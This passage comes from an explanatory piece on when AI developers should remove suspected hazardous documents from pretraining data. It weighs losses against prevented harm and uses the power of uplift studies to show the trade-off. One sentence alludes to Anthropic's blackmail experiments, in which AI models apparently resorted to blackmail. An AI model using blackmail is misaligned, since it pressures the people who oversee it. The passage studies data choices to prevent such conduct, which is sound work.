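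One reason to wait is that a developer could have many suspicions to act on, and acting on all of them could lose more than it prevents. Suppose there are 20 suspected hazards, each with a 5% chance of being real, with q at 0.5 and the other values as before. On average, one of them is real. Removing all 20 would mean a loss of 1,000 and prevent an expected 500 of harm. The losses may also interact, since 20 narrow filters could together remove much of what a biologist wants from the model.

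A developer who acts too soon may also change the wrong thing. For example, without its blackmail experiments, Anthropic might have deleted stories about evil AI instead of adding stories about good AI, which probably works better. If a developer misidentifies the source of a hazard, q in the formula is close to zero, but the full cost remains.

Waiting makes sense only if the test is good enough to change the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies of harmful uplift to put avoiding missed dangers ahead of avoiding false alarms, the reverse of the usual priority in behavioural science, because a missed danger does more harm. They recommend enough participants to detect a fivefold uplift at least 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the invented example, finding no significant effect in such a study would lower the chance of a real hazard from 20% to about 1%, and the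 developer could safely leave the documents in. The same result from a smaller study that detects the uplift only half the time would lower it to about 12%. At q = 0.5, the developer should then still remove the documents.

A developer can wait for such a trial before publishing a model's weights, because the model already exists. Before pretraining, the developer can run the trial only on an earlier model, and a reassuring result may not hold for a more capable successor.
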